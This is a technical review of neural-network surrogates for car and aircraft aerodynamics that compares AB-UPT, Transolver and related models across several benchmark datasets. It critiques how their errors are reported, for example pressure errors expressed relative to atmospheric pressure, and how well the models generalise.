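F ≈ Σ ( −(pᵢ − p∞) nᵢ + τᵢ ) Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the area of face i, and the other symbols keep their earlier meaning.

Pressure contributes more than friction to a passenger car's drag. According to *CarBench*, high pressure on the nose and low pressure behind the tail often account for as much as 80 to 90 percent of the total.

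Because the force is a sum, errors at individual points can cancel. If the network predicts slightly too much pressure on one face and too little on the next, the predicted drag hardly changes. Errors with the same sign across the whole tail add up instead. A car with a drag coefficient of 0.3 and a reference area of 2.5 square metres has about 413 newtons of drag at 30 metres per second. If the network predicts 5 pascals too little pressure over 2 square metres of the tail, the predicted drag rises by 10 newtons, or 2.4 percent. A small average error in the pressure field doesn't guarantee an accurate drag value, so researchers have to measure both.

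### Four ways to measure the error

With y for the solver's values, ŷ for the predictions, ȳ for the average of the solver's values and N for the number of values, the usual measures are:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |ŷ − y|

relative L1 error = Σ |ŷ − y| / Σ |y|

relative L2 error = √Σ(ŷ − y)² / √Σy²

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The mean absolute error has a physical unit, such as pascals. The relative errors have no unit, so they are easier to compare between quantities, but they depend on how far the solver's values are from zero. When a car's lift is close to zero, a small error in newtons becomes a large percentage.

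R² compares the model with a baseline that predicts the average value for every design. A perfect model scores 1, and the baseline scores 0. The root-mean-square error equals the standard deviation of the solver's values times √(1 − R²), so the error at a given R² depends on how much the designs differ. If the drag coefficients in a test set have a standard deviation of 0.02, an R² of 0.98 means a typical error of about 0.003. With twice the standard deviation, the same R² would mean twice the error.

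### DrivAerML

DrivAerML is the hardest public test for AB-UPT on cars. Its cars are all variants of one notchback, a saloon with a separate boot. The table gives relative L2 errors in percent on the 50 test cars for AB-UPT and some of the models Alkin and colleagues compared it with.

| Model | Surface pressure | Surface friction | Air pressure | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
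| LNO | 20.51 | 36.44 | 27.02 | 23.27 | 173.0 |
| UPT with larger decoder | 7.44 | 12.93 | 10.05 | 8.74 | 90.2 |
| Transolver | 4.81 | 8.95 | 7.74 | 6.78 | 38.4 |
| OFormer | 4.48 | 8.92 | 7.10 | 6.64 | 60.4 |
| Plain transformer | 4.35 | 8.26 | 6.27 | 6.21 | 47.9 |
| AB-UPT | 3.82 | 7.29 | 6.08 | 5.93 | 35.1 |

LNO, OFormer and Transolver are all transformers that avoid comparing every point with every other. Transolver, the most important competing model in later comparisons, sorts the points into a few hundred groups and applies attention between the groups.

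AB-UPT has the lowest error in every column, but its lead over the plain transformer is modest, at 12 percent for surface pressure and 3 percent for air pressure. Its vorticity error is still 35 percent. The weaker models do badly on vorticity, and LNO's error exceeds the 100 percent that a model would score by predicting no spin anywhere.

Emmi AI's researchers ran all these models themselves, so the comparison depends on how well they trained the competing models. They trained each model five times, reported the median result, and tuned the learning rate for competing models that used a different optimiser. They left out Transolver++, a successor to Transolver with no public code, because their own reconstruction of it performed worse than Transolver.

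The researchers also compared AB-UPT with NVIDIA's DoMINO model, using the errors DoMINO's developers had published. They used the same train-test split as those developers, in which a fifth of the test cars have drag values outside the training range. AB-UPT's surface pressure error was 3.76 percent, against 15.05 percent for DoMINO. The unfamiliar drag values evidently raised AB-UPT's average error very little, although all the cars are variants of the same notchback.

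To calculate drag and lift, Alkin and colleagues predicted pressure and friction at all 8.8 million surface points of each test car and added up the forces. They describe the agreement with the solver as "near-perfect", based on R². This is encouraging, because a designer would act on drag and lift. But 50 variants of one car are a small sample, and R² does not show whether the model can rank two cars whose drag differs by one percent.

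The errors in the table were also measured using points from the solver's own mesh, which an engineer with a new design doesn't have. When the researchers trained AB-UPT to work from the CAD surface and evenly spread points in the air, the surface pressure error rose only from 3.82 to 4.14 percent and the velocity error from 5.93 to 6.64 percent. The vorticity error more than doubled, to 76.5 percent. An engineer can therefore skip the mesh with little loss of accuracy when predicting the drag of a new shape, but not when studying the eddies in its wake.

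### SHIFT-SUV

The second test uses sport utility vehicles from SHIFT-SUV, the Luminary Cloud dataset. Its designers started from the estate and fastback versions of the AeroSUV, an open reference car. They varied ten dimensions, such as ride height, windshield angle and rear overhang, and Honda advised them on how much to vary each one. As in DrivAerML, the solver computes the large eddies directly, but on only about 45 million cells.

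Alkin and colleagues used the roughly 1,996 full-scale simulations, half of estates and half of fastbacks, with the 80/10/10 split described earlier. These are the mean absolute errors for the estates. The errors for the fastbacks are almost the same.

| Model | Surface pressure (Pa) | Surface friction (Pa) | Air pressure (Pa) | Air velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 42.85 | 0.2125 | 682 | 1.526 |
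| Transolver | 8.04 | 0.0353 | 2.96 | 0.235 |
| Plain transformer | 7.70 | 0.0335 | 2.78 | 0.217 |
| AB-UPT | 7.37 | 0.0318 | 2.72 | 0.206 |
| AB-UPT, larger version | 6.47 | 0.0285 | 2.56 | 0.189 |

The models rank in the same order as on DrivAerML, but the gaps are smaller. At the same network width, AB-UPT's surface pressure error is 4 percent below the plain transformer's and 8 percent below Transolver's. Doubling the width reduces the error by a further 12 percent, more than switching architectures does, although the researchers trained the wider version only once.

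DoMINO's result looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the model. Its average pressure error, 682 pascals, is larger than the pressure rise at the car's nose, where the oncoming air stops. Predicting undisturbed air everywhere would give a smaller error.

### A pressure error of 0.0064 percent

Alkin and colleagues also report that the larger AB-UPT predicts surface pressure on these cars with a relative L1 error of 0.0064 percent and a relative L2 error of 0.0142 percent. The relative L2 error on DrivAerML was 3.82 percent, about 270 times as large.

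The difference comes from the denominator, which is apparently the absolute pressure of the air. Dividing the mean absolute error of 6.47 by the relative error of 0.000064 gives about 101,000, and atmospheric pressure at sea level is about 101,325 pascals. The error tables have no units, but this match implies pascals. Similarly, dividing the velocity error of 0.189 by the relative error of 2.25 percent gives an average velocity component of 8.4, which is plausible in metres per second for air that arrives at 30 along one of three axes.

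Atmospheric pressure is a poor yardstick because it pushes on the car equally from all sides. Over a closed surface these pushes add up to zero, so they contribute nothing to drag or lift. What matters is how far the pressure at each point departs from atmospheric. The natural scale for these departures is the dynamic pressure, which is also part of the drag coefficient:

½ρv² = ½ × 1.225 × 30² ≈ 551 Pa

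Relative to this, an error of 6.47 pascals is about 1.2 percent. That is a good result, but nearly 200 times the published percentage. Dividing by absolute pressure would make even a useless model look accurate. A model that predicted atmospheric pressure everywhere on the car and was wrong by 150 pascals on average would have a relative error of 0.15 percent.

Even 1.2 percent makes the error look a little too small, because the pressure on most of a car's surface differs from atmospheric pressure by less than the full dynamic pressure. If the average difference were a quarter of the dynamic pressure, the relative L1 error would be 4.7 percent, close to the results on DrivAerML.

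Multiplying the published L2 percentage by atmospheric pressure gives a root-mean-square error of about 14 pascals, more than twice the mean absolute error. The ratio would be about 1.25 if the errors followed a bell curve. Most of the surface must therefore have smaller errors than the average, with much larger errors in a few places.

### CarBench and the ranking of models

The most thorough outside test is *CarBench*, which researchers at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute published in December 2025 and have since extended. *CarBench* covers only surface pressure and uses cars from DrivAerNet++, with 5,819 for training, 1,148 for validation and 1,154 for testing. The cars include fastbacks, notchbacks and estates, with open and closed wheels.

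| Model | Relative L2 error (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, trained by Emmi AI | 13.6 | 0.961 |
| TransolverLarge | 14.6 | 0.960 |
| Transolver | 15.0 | 0.958 |
| AB-UPT, retrained for CarBench | 15.4 | 0.958 |
| Transolver++ | 15.7 | 0.954 |
| TripNet | 16.2 | 0.954 |
| PointTransformer | 19.1 | 0.936 |
| RegDGCNN | 20.1 | 0.933 |
| PointNet | 38.0 | 0.764 |

AB-UPT ranked first with a network that Emmi AI trained and supplied. The CarBench team evaluated that network themselves and confirmed its accuracy. They trained all the other models and also retrained AB-UPT from scratch, following Emmi AI's settings as closely as they could. The retrained network ranked below TransolverLarge and Transolver.

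One explanation is that training matters about as much as architecture at this level. When the CarBench team trained the models with one shared set of settings, TransolverLarge's error rose from 14.6 to 15.6 percent, a change as large as its original gap to Emmi AI's AB-UPT. The team also trained each model only once per set-up, so luck may account for part of the difference. CarBench supports placing AB-UPT among the best models for this task, but it doesn't show that the architecture beats Transolver when other people train it.

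The errors of 14 percent are hard to compare with the much lower errors on DrivAerML because the datasets differ in their cars, solvers and meshes. Dividing by the dynamic pressure again puts the errors on a common scale. On DrivAerNet++, where the air also arrives at 30 metres per second, the mean absolute error of Emmi AI's network is about 2.4 percent of the dynamic pressure. That is twice the error of the larger AB-UPT on the sport utility vehicles, even though DrivAerNet++ provided more than three times as many training cars. A likely reason is that the cars in DrivAerNet++ vary more in shape.

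Small differences in error are less reliable when the test set is small. With 1,154 test cars, the uncertainty in AB-UPT's relative L2 error is about ±0.24 percentage points. CarBench estimates that this would widen to about ±1.2 points with 50 cars. On DrivAerML, with 50 test cars, AB-UPT led the plain transformer by only half a point. The uncertainty there is probably smaller than ±1.2 points, because DrivAerML's cars resemble one another more closely. AB-UPT also led on every quantity, but the exact size of its lead is not reliable.

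CarBench also confirms that query points are useful in practice. Interpolating pressure across the whole surface from predictions at 10,000 points per car roughly doubled AB-UPT's error on a sample of 61 cars, from 13.1 to 26.9 percent. The error was 13.5 percent when AB-UPT predicted every point directly. The benchmark doesn't include drag or lift, so the evidence for AB-UPT's accuracy on those still comes from its developers.

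Two papers from 2026 suggest that other models have caught up with AB-UPT. In *SMART*, Hagnberger and Niepert (2026) present a transformer that needs only points on the car's surface and no simulation mesh. They report that it matches and often beats models that take the mesh as input, and they include the standard AB-UPT among these. They object to such models because creating the mesh for even a simple car-like block can take 30 minutes, far longer than the prediction itself. AB-UPT's CAD version already addresses part of this objection, with the slightly lower pressure accuracy described above. SMART also uses an idea from AB-UPT, since its links between encoder and decoder work much like anchor attention.

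The other paper, *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026), covers five models that researchers from Siemens and Stanford trained on DrivAerML. AB-UPT was not among them. Their best model, GeoTransolver, had a pressure error of 3.7 percent. Their Transolver had 4.2 percent, compared with the 4.8 percent that Emmi AI's researchers obtained for Transolver. The two groups used different set-ups, so these figures cannot show that GeoTransolver is more accurate than AB-UPT, but they do indicate that AB-UPT's 3.8 percent is no longer exceptional.

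### Unfamiliar cars

The rankings so far all use test cars that resemble the training cars, but accuracy falls when they differ, as the results for sport utility vehicles show. AB-UPT predicted drag well for both fastbacks and estates, and lift well for fastbacks, but it made larger errors in the lift of some estates. Most estates have a lift below −200 newtons, meaning that the air presses them onto the road, but a few have a lift of up to +100 newtons. Alkin and colleagues split the cars into training and test sets at random, so the network was trained on very few of these unusual estates. They expect that more simulations of such shapes would reduce the errors.

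This weakness is a problem for design work because an engineer who uses a surrogate to search for a better car is looking for unusual values. A random test set contains few of them, so the average error can be low even though the model is unreliable for the designs the search finds.

*CarBench* includes a harder test that leaves entire body styles out of the training data. Only Transolver and Transolver++ were tested this way, so the results show how this kind of model behaves but do not measure AB-UPT. The table gives Transolver's relative L2 errors.

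| Trained on | Tested on | Training cars | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | Notchbacks | 5,374 | 17 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | Estates | 5,388 | 24 |
| Fastbacks | Estates and notchbacks | 4,265 | 25 |
| Estates | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 1,108 | 40 |
| Notchbacks | Estates and fastbacks | 1,122 | 43 |
| Estates and notchbacks | Fastbacks | 2,231 | 49 |

With all three styles in training, Transolver's error was 15 percent. It was almost as accurate on notchbacks when trained without them, but its error on fastbacks was more than three times as large when they were left out. Fastbacks make up about two thirds of the dataset, so leaving them out means training on far fewer cars as well as less variety, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

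Moving to another dataset is harder still, because the solver, mesh and air speed change along with the cars. Nerrise and colleagues tested their five DrivAerML models on other datasets without further training. Transolver's pressure error rose from 4 percent on DrivAerML to 102 percent on DrivAerNet++ and 73 percent on a sample of quarter-scale cars from SHIFT-SUV. The change in air speed may explain part of this. Surface pressure grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a model trained only at DrivAerML's 38.9 metres per second that cannot adjust for speed would predict pressures 68 percent too high at 30 metres per second.

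Fine-tuning is the usual remedy, but it did not reliably help here. With ten simulations of the quarter-scale cars, a fine-tuned Transolver had an error of 9.7 percent, compared with 10.3 percent when trained from scratch on the same ten. GeoTransolver did better from scratch, with an error of 6.7 percent compared with 8.1 percent when fine-tuned. Across all the models and datasets, fine-tuning won fewer than half of the comparisons, and it made the models less accurate on the cars they were first trained on. This matters for Mistral's proposal to adapt one class of model to many problems, though AB-UPT might behave differently. The low errors after only ten simulations suggest that the SHIFT-SUV cars, which have two base shapes and ten adjustable dimensions, are a fairly easy test.

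A related problem may explain why AB-UPT's training became unstable on a mix of full-scale and quarter-scale cars, although training on either scale alone caused no trouble. Emmi AI's researchers suspect that when a parameter update reduced the error for a large car, it increased the error for a small one. This is plausible because the air speeds differ. Nerrise and colleagues list 50 metres per second for the quarter-scale cars and 30 for the full-scale ones. The dynamic pressure is therefore 2.8 times as high for the quarter-scale cars, so the network must predict very different pressures for two cars of identical shape.

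Nerrise and colleagues address this kind of conflict during fine-tuning with a method they call Georeplay. At each step, it computes one update from the new cars and another from similar cars in the original dataset, and it uses the second only if both point in broadly the same direction. In 77 of 80 settings, the method reduced the loss of accuracy on the original dataset. Accuracy on the new cars was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

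## Accuracy on aircraft wings

At moderate speeds, the flow around a well-designed wing is easier for a surrogate to predict than the flow around a car, because the wing doesn't leave a large churning wake. But airliners cruise at roughly 80 to 85 percent of the speed of sound, where shock waves form over the wing. Neural networks tend to predict shock waves badly because they are very abrupt changes in the flow.

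### Shock waves

An airliner at Mach 0.85 flies slower than sound, but the air speeds up as it passes over the curved top of the wing and can exceed the speed of sound there. Engineers call a flow with both slower and faster regions transonic. The supersonic region usually ends in a shock wave, where the air slows abruptly and its pressure jumps. If the shock stands at right angles to the flow, the size of the jump follows from the local Mach number M just ahead of it:

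p₂ / p₁ = 1 + (2γ / (γ + 1)) (M² − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures before and after the shock, and γ is 1.4 for air. At M = 1.3, the pressure rises by 80 percent within a small fraction of a millimetre. A strong shock can also make the thin layer of slowed air along the wing detach from the surface behind the shock, which reduces lift and adds drag.

A large local error in pressure can leave the lift almost unchanged. Suppose a network predicts the right pressure jump on a cross-section of the wing but places it too far back by 1 percent of the chord, the wing's width from front to back. Within that strip, the predicted pressure is wrong by the entire jump. If the jump equals half the dynamic pressure, the cross-section's lift coefficient changes by only 0.005, or about 1 percent of a typical value of 0.5.

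When the network cannot determine exactly where the shock is, its prediction depends on the training loss. Squared error favours the average of all the possible positions, which turns the jump into a ramp. Absolute error favours the median, which keeps the jump sharp but may put it in the wrong place. Sampling matters too, because a shock fills very little of the air and a random sample may contain few points near it. Hagnberger and Niepert list this as a limitation of their model, SMART.

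Shocks remain difficult even for physics-informed networks, whose training objective includes the flow equations. Wassing, Langer and Bekemeyer (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Inviscid Transonic Flows around an Airfoil*, report that earlier networks of this type could handle subsonic flow around a wing section but failed on transonic flow because of the shocks.

Zafar, Abuhanieh and Yiğit (2026) warn in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft* that average errors can hide local ones at shocks. Their network, built at Turkish Aerospace Industries, has an extra loss term that compares its predicted differences between neighbouring cells with the solver's. Half of the samples for this term come preferentially from places where the differences are large. The researchers still use a conventional solver to correct every prediction, because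 they do not consider surrogates reliable enough on their own for certification.

### SHIFT-Wing

All the aircraft in SHIFT-Wing are variants of NASA's Common Research Model, an open design for comparing simulations and experiments. Boeing based it on the 777, modified the wing, and designed it to cruise at Mach 0.85, according to *Probabilistic Analysis of Aircraft Using Multi-Fidelity Aerodynamics Databases* (2022). Luminary Cloud kept only the fuselage and wing and varied seven parameters, including the wing's sweep, twist and aspect ratio (its length relative to its front-to-back width).

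The dataset has 1,138 simulations at Mach 0.5, where no shocks form, and 560 at Mach 0.85, where shocks form complex three-dimensional patterns. All are steady RANS simulations at angles of attack from 0 to 4 degrees. This range leaves out some of the hardest flow. On the Common Research Model at Mach 0.85, the air separates above 4 degrees and RANS predictions become much less certain, according to the *User Manual for the SU2 EQUiPS Module* (2020). SHIFT-Wing has since grown to more than 3,000 simulations, according to Aerospace America's *Physics can revolutionize AI simulations for better design*, but the results below use the original 1,698.

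Alkin and colleagues trained a separate network for each speed on 80 percent of the simulations and tested it on 10 percent. At Mach 0.85, this meant 448 simulations for training and about 56 for testing. The table gives mean absolute errors, with pressure and friction in pascals and velocity in metres per second.

| Model | Surface pressure, Mach 0.5 | Friction, Mach 0.5 | Velocity, Mach 0.5 | Surface pressure, Mach 0.85 | Friction, Mach 0.85 | Velocity, Mach 0.85 |
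|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoMINO | 207 | 0.547 | 2.98 | 743 | 1.62 | 9.49 |
| Transolver | 8.24 | 0.559 | 3.04 | 30.7 | 1.486 | 6.77 |
| Plain transformer | 5.78 | 0.551 | 2.37 | 19.3 | 1.464 | 4.40 |
| AB-UPT | 5.60 | 0.550 | 2.38 | 18.6 | 1.461 | 4.35 |
| AB-UPT, trained twice as long | 5.24 | 0.549 | 2.30 | 17.7 | 1.459 | 4.23 |

AB-UPT's lead over the plain transformer is even smaller on wings than on cars. The longer-trained AB-UPT has published relative L1 errors for surface pressure of 0.022 percent at Mach 0.5 and 0.079 percent at Mach 0.85. The friction errors are far larger, at 12.5 and 13.3 percent, and the velocity errors are 9.6 and 9.5 percent.

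The pressure errors look tiny partly because they are percentages of absolute pressure, as in the car results. The figures imply an air pressure of about 24,000 pascals, which is normal at an airliner's cruising height. The dynamic pressure of air is 0.7p∞M², or about 4,200 pascals at Mach 0.5 and 12,100 at Mach 0.85. As percentages of dynamic pressure, the errors are about 0.12 and 0.15 percent, still several times lower than the 1.2 percent for sport utility vehicles. This is probably because the aircraft closely resemble one another, the air mostly stays attached to them, and steady RANS produces smoother fields than large-eddy simulation.

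Shocks seem to affect how the errors are distributed. For pressure in the air at Mach 0.5, the root-mean-square error is about 2.7 times the mean absolute error. At Mach 0.85 the ratio is about 5, so a few places must have errors far above the average. Alkin and colleagues do not break the errors down by region, but misplaced or blurred shocks would produce this pattern.

### Accurate forces from less accurate fields

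Alkin and colleagues added up the predicted pressure and friction to get drag and lift, which matched the solver's values with an R² of 1.0 at both speeds. No test aircraft had an error above 2 percent.

A high R² is easy to reach on this dataset. Lift rises almost in proportion to the angle of attack as long as the air stays attached to the wing, so a range of 0 to 4 degrees produces very different lift values. In *GeoTransolver*, Adams, Ranade and colleagues (2025) tested several models from NVIDIA's software on the same SHIFT-Wing split. All of them reached an R² of 1.0, including a DoMINO network whose surface pressure error was more than 20 times AB-UPT's. They conclude that the forces "do not discriminate" between models on this dataset.

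The 2 percent limit is more useful to an engineer. If an airliner has a drag coefficient of 0.025, 2 percent is 0.0005, or five "drag counts" of 0.0001 each. Predictions that close are accurate enough to reject poor designs early in a project, but may not be later, when the remaining candidates can differ by only a few counts.

The forces can be this accurate despite friction errors of 13 percent because local errors partly cancel in the sum, as they do on cars. If the errors in N equally large regions were independent and averaged zero, the error in the average force per area would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so with 100 regions it would be a tenth of the typical local error. Errors on neighbouring faces tend to be similar, so N is much smaller than the number of faces, but much of the error still cancels.

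Lift also depends very little on friction, because pressure pushes at right angles to the surface while friction acts along it. Drag is a stricter test because friction can account for around half of an airliner's drag. If a network overestimated friction by 13 percent everywhere, it would overestimate drag by 6 or 7 percent. The actual drag errors were at most 2 percent, so most of the friction errors must cancel.

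The same effect appears at much higher speeds. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026), the surrogate's drag error was 1.24 percent, less than half its pointwise pressure error, because the pressure errors alternated in sign along the body. According to the paper, such a model may be accurate enough for a design study but not for assessing local heating of the material.

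Local pressure errors can also cancel out in the total force on a wing. Alkin and colleagues compared predicted and simulated pressure along three slices of the wing, near the fuselage, halfway out and near the tip. For the worst test aircraft at Mach 0.85, the two agreed well on only two of the slices. An engineer who needs the loads on a particular part of the wing therefore can't rely on an accurate total. Alkin and colleagues report drag and lift but not the pitching moment, which tends to tip the nose up or down and is more sensitive to the position of a shock because it weights each force by its distance from a reference point.

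They also tested how few simulations the network needs to predict lift at Mach 0.85. The median and maximum errors grew steadily as they reduced the training set from 448 simulations, but they still judged accuracy to be high with only 56. This is promising for companies that can't afford thousands of simulations. The test is fairly easy, though, because lift depends so regularly on the angle of attack and only seven dimensions vary. A simple formula fitted to the same 56 lift values might have done well too, but the paper doesn't make that comparison. It also doesn't repeat the test for drag.

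### Why the friction errors barely differ

The friction errors hardly depend on the model. At Mach 0.5, all five friction errors in the table are between 0.547 and 0.559 pascals, and DoMINO, which has by far the worst pressure error, has the lowest friction error. Training AB-UPT for twice as long reduced its pressure error by 6 percent but its friction error by only 0.2 percent. Adams and colleagues found much the same with their own models, whose friction errors ranged from about 10 to 13 percent.

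Alkin and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is numerical noise in the solver's friction values. Friction depends on how quickly the air speed changes next to the skin, so it is sensitive to small irregularities in the mesh. Emmi AI's researchers later found unphysical streaks in the friction values of another wing dataset, made with a different solver. Nobody has shown that SHIFT-Wing has the same problem, but if it does, part of the 13 percent error comes from the training data, and no better architecture would remove it.

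Velocity errors, by contrast, vary a lot between studies. Adams and colleagues report about 2 percent for GeoTransolver and 9.5 percent for AB-UPT. But they took AB-UPT's result from Alkin and colleagues instead of training the model themselves. The two groups' results also differ for Transolver, for which Adams and colleagues report 3.6 percent at Mach 0.5, while Alkin and colleagues measured a mean absolute error that corresponds to about 13 percent. Much of GeoTransolver's apparent lead may therefore come from differences in training or in how the groups calculated the error.

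### One network for two speeds

Training on estate and fastback cars together had made AB-UPT more accurate on both, but training one network on both flight speeds led to larger surface pressure errors. They were 5.70 pascals at Mach 0.5 and 18.89 at Mach 0.85, compared with 5.24 and 17.7 for networks trained on each speed separately.

That comparison favours the separate networks, because each received as many updates as the joint network received for both speeds combined. When each received half as many, so that the totals matched, their pressure errors were 5.60 and 18.6 pascals. These errors are only 1 or 2 percent lower than the joint network's, and the joint network was slightly more accurate on velocity. Combining the speeds therefore did not improve accuracy overall, but it did little harm.

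Alkin and colleagues suspect that the two flows are too different for the network to transfer what it learns from one to the other. This is plausible because a network cannot learn where shocks form from simulations at Mach 0.5, which contain no shocks. GeoTransolver's results suggest that one network can cover both speeds. Adams and colleagues trained GeoTransolver on the combined data and supplied the Mach number and angle of attack at every layer. Its surface pressure errors were 0.021 and 0.081 percent, almost the same as those of the two separate AB-UPT networks.

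These results support Mistral's claim of "one model serving an entire design family" if the family consists of variants of one aircraft. They give no reason to expect that having simulations at Mach 0.5 would reduce the number of designs a company needs to simulate at Mach 0.85. They also don't cover the speeds in between, where shocks first appear, because SHIFT-Wing has no simulations there.

### When the mesh reveals the answer

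The errors in the SHIFT-Wing table are for networks whose input points came from the solver's own mesh. For these aircraft, Luminary Cloud's software solves the flow on a coarse mesh, adds cells where the flow changes sharply, and solves again, repeating this several times. In the final mesh, cells are concentrated around the shocks. A network given points from this mesh can therefore infer part of the result, the location of the shocks, from where the points are densest.

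An engineer with a new wing doesn't have such a mesh, because making one requires running the simulation that the surrogate is meant to replace. The engineer does have a CAD model, which software can convert into a surface of roughly equal triangles, called a tessellation. When Alkin and colleagues gave tessellations to a network trained on solver meshes, its drag and lift predictions became much worse, even though the aircraft's shape was the same.

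They solved the problem with the same kind of CAD training as for cars, which takes AB-UPT's anchor and query points from different sources:

1. The surface anchors and the input to the geometry branch come from the CAD tessellation.
2. The anchors in the air come from a regular grid.
3. The query points come from the solver's mesh, and the loss covers only these points.

Because query points only receive information, the network can no longer infer a shock's position from the mesh density and must learn to predict it from the shape, the angle of attack and the evenly spread points. Once the network is trained, an engineer can request predictions on the CAD triangles and add up the forces there. Alkin and colleagues report that drag and lift at Mach 0.85 again agreed closely with the solver.

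They show only the forces for this version, and an outside test suggests that it predicts the surrounding air much less accurately. Hagnberger and Niepert trained AB-UPT both with and without the solver's mesh. On SHIFT-Wing, removing the mesh raised the surface pressure error by only about a tenth, but the velocity error rose from 16 to 39 percent. SMART had a velocity error of 15 percent without the mesh, so a model can predict velocity more accurately without it. However, Hagnberger and Niepert developed SMART and may have tuned it better than its competitors.

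The problem also occurs with meshes that do not adapt to the flow. Hagnberger and Niepert tested SUVs as well, using a CAD surface and evenly spread points in the air. With these inputs, the velocity error of the AB-UPT version trained on solver meshes rose from about 7 percent to 141 percent, which is worse than predicting still air. The version trained without solver meshes had an error of 7 percent. It therefore matters to a buyer which kind of input developers used to measure a model's accuracy.

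### Thirty thousand simpler wings

*Going with the Speed of Sound* (2025), by Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues at Emmi AI, presents Emmi-Wing, a dataset of 29,727 steady RANS simulations of wings without a fuselage. It covers a much wider range of flight conditions than SHIFT-Wing, but with simpler shapes. The wings vary in span, root chord, sweep, and taper, which is the ratio of the tip chord to the root chord. According to *FSAN* (2026), which uses the same data, the angle of attack ranges from −10 to 10 degrees and the Mach number from 0.43 to 0.87. Unlike SHIFT-Wing, Emmi-Wing covers the speeds in between.

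The researchers trained four models on 25,727 simulations and tested them on three sets of 1,000. The first set comes from a region at the centre of the parameter ranges that they removed from the training data. The second is a random sample. The third consists of the outermost parameter combinations, such as an unusually long wing with strong sweep at high speed. The table gives relative L2 errors in percent.

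| Test set | Model | Surface pressure | Friction | Air pressure | Velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central region | AB-UPT | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Random | AB-UPT | 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Outermost | AB-UPT | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Outermost | Transolver | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| Outermost | Plain transformer | 0.9 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
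| Outermost | PointNet | 12.0 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 40.2 | 54.3 |

AB-UPT and Transolver are about equally accurate except on vorticity. PointNet, an older network without attention, does far worse. AB-UPT's errors are two to seven times as large on the outermost wings as on those in the central region, but still moderate. Its R² on the outermost wings was 1.0 for lift and 0.998 for drag. The drag errors were largest for wings with high drag, which a designer would probably reject.

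A single network handled the whole range of speeds, as long as it received the inflow conditions. Without them, its surface pressure error on the random test set rose from 0.5 to about 11 percent. Also giving it the wing's dimensions as numbers made almost no difference, because the network could infer them from the points on the surface.

Some of the simulations contained the unphysical streaks in friction mentioned above, and AB-UPT predicted a smooth field in their place. Paischer and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' tendency to learn smooth patterns more easily than fine detail, and they suggest that the surrogate may be better than the solver in this respect. But the same tendency could also smooth out a real shock, so a smoother prediction is not necessarily more accurate.

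The researchers also used AB-UPT to find failed simulations. When its error on a simulation was unusually high, they inspected that simulation by hand, found faults such as a poor mesh, and removed it from the dataset. This is a practical use for a surrogate, but it means AB-UPT's errors influenced which data it was later tested on.

### The trade-off between lift and drag

Wing designers want high lift and low drag. For each wing, engineers plot lift against drag at many angles of attack. The line from the origin that just touches this curve marks the angle with the highest ratio of lift to drag. Engineers compare the curves of different wings to find the designs with the best trade-offs, which form the Pareto front.

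Paischer and colleagues tested whether AB-UPT could reproduce these curves for a wing whose combination of span, root chord and taper is not in the dataset. They ran 248 new simulations, with eight sweep angles from 0 to 70 degrees and angles of attack from −30 to 30 degrees. Only 55 fall within the training ranges, which end at a sweep angle of 40 degrees and an angle of attack of 10 degrees.

AB-UPT's best lift-to-drag ratios matched the solver's well for sweep angles up to 50 degrees but diverged at larger ones. Over all 248 simulations, R² was 0.911 for lift and 0.804 for drag. These values correspond to typical errors of about 30 and 44 percent of the standard deviation, which would be too large for design work, although Paischer and colleagues call the correlation high. The solver is also a questionable reference at angles of attack of 20 or 30 degrees, where the air separates from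 most wings and the flow becomes unsteady. A steady RANS simulation cannot capture this unsteady flow.

The test also showed that the network had not fully learned a basic symmetry. Every wing in the dataset has the same cross-section, the NACA 0012, whose upper and lower halves are mirror images. The flow at −20 degrees should therefore be the mirror image of the flow at 20 degrees. But AB-UPT was more accurate at positive angles than at negative angles, and the training data covered both equally.

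### Other wings and aircraft

All the Emmi-Wing shapes share this one cross-section, so the dataset cannot show how well a model handles a new one. Real wings are more complicated. The Boeing 787's wing thickness falls from 14.5 percent of the chord at the centreline to about 9 percent at the tip, according to measurements in *SuperWing* (2025). Its aspect ratio is 9.2, while the most slender wing within Emmi-Wing's ranges has an aspect ratio of only about 6, even if the stated span covers just one side of the aircraft.

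In *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) trained the SMART network on Emmi-Wing alone and applied it, without further training, to a passenger aircraft at roughly take-off and landing speed. The error, averaged over pressure, friction and velocity, was 110 percent. A network trained jointly on six datasets of cars and wings had an error of 90 percent, which is also too high to be useful.

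Fine-tuning helped much more. With eight simulations of the passenger aircraft, the joint network's error fell to 33 percent, compared with 63 percent for a network trained from scratch on the same eight. For a combat aircraft, the joint network's error was 10 percent and that of the network trained from scratch was 23 percent. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained only on DrivAerML's cars before fine-tuning also reached 10 percent on the combat aircraft, so some of what a network learns about cars carries over to aircraft.

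They found a similar benefit with AB-UPT. These results support Mistral's plan to adapt one class of model to many problems more than the mixed fine-tuning results on cars do. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues divided every pressure by the dynamic pressure before training, so a change in air speed did not change the scale of the values. Even so, a 33 percent error on the passenger aircraft is far too large for design work, and a company would need more than eight simulations of its own.

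## Predicting car crashes

The aerodynamics models predict one fixed field per design, because the average flow around a car or wing at constant speed does not change. In a crash, the front of the car collapses in about a tenth of a second, and engineers need to know how the structure moves and bends throughout that time.

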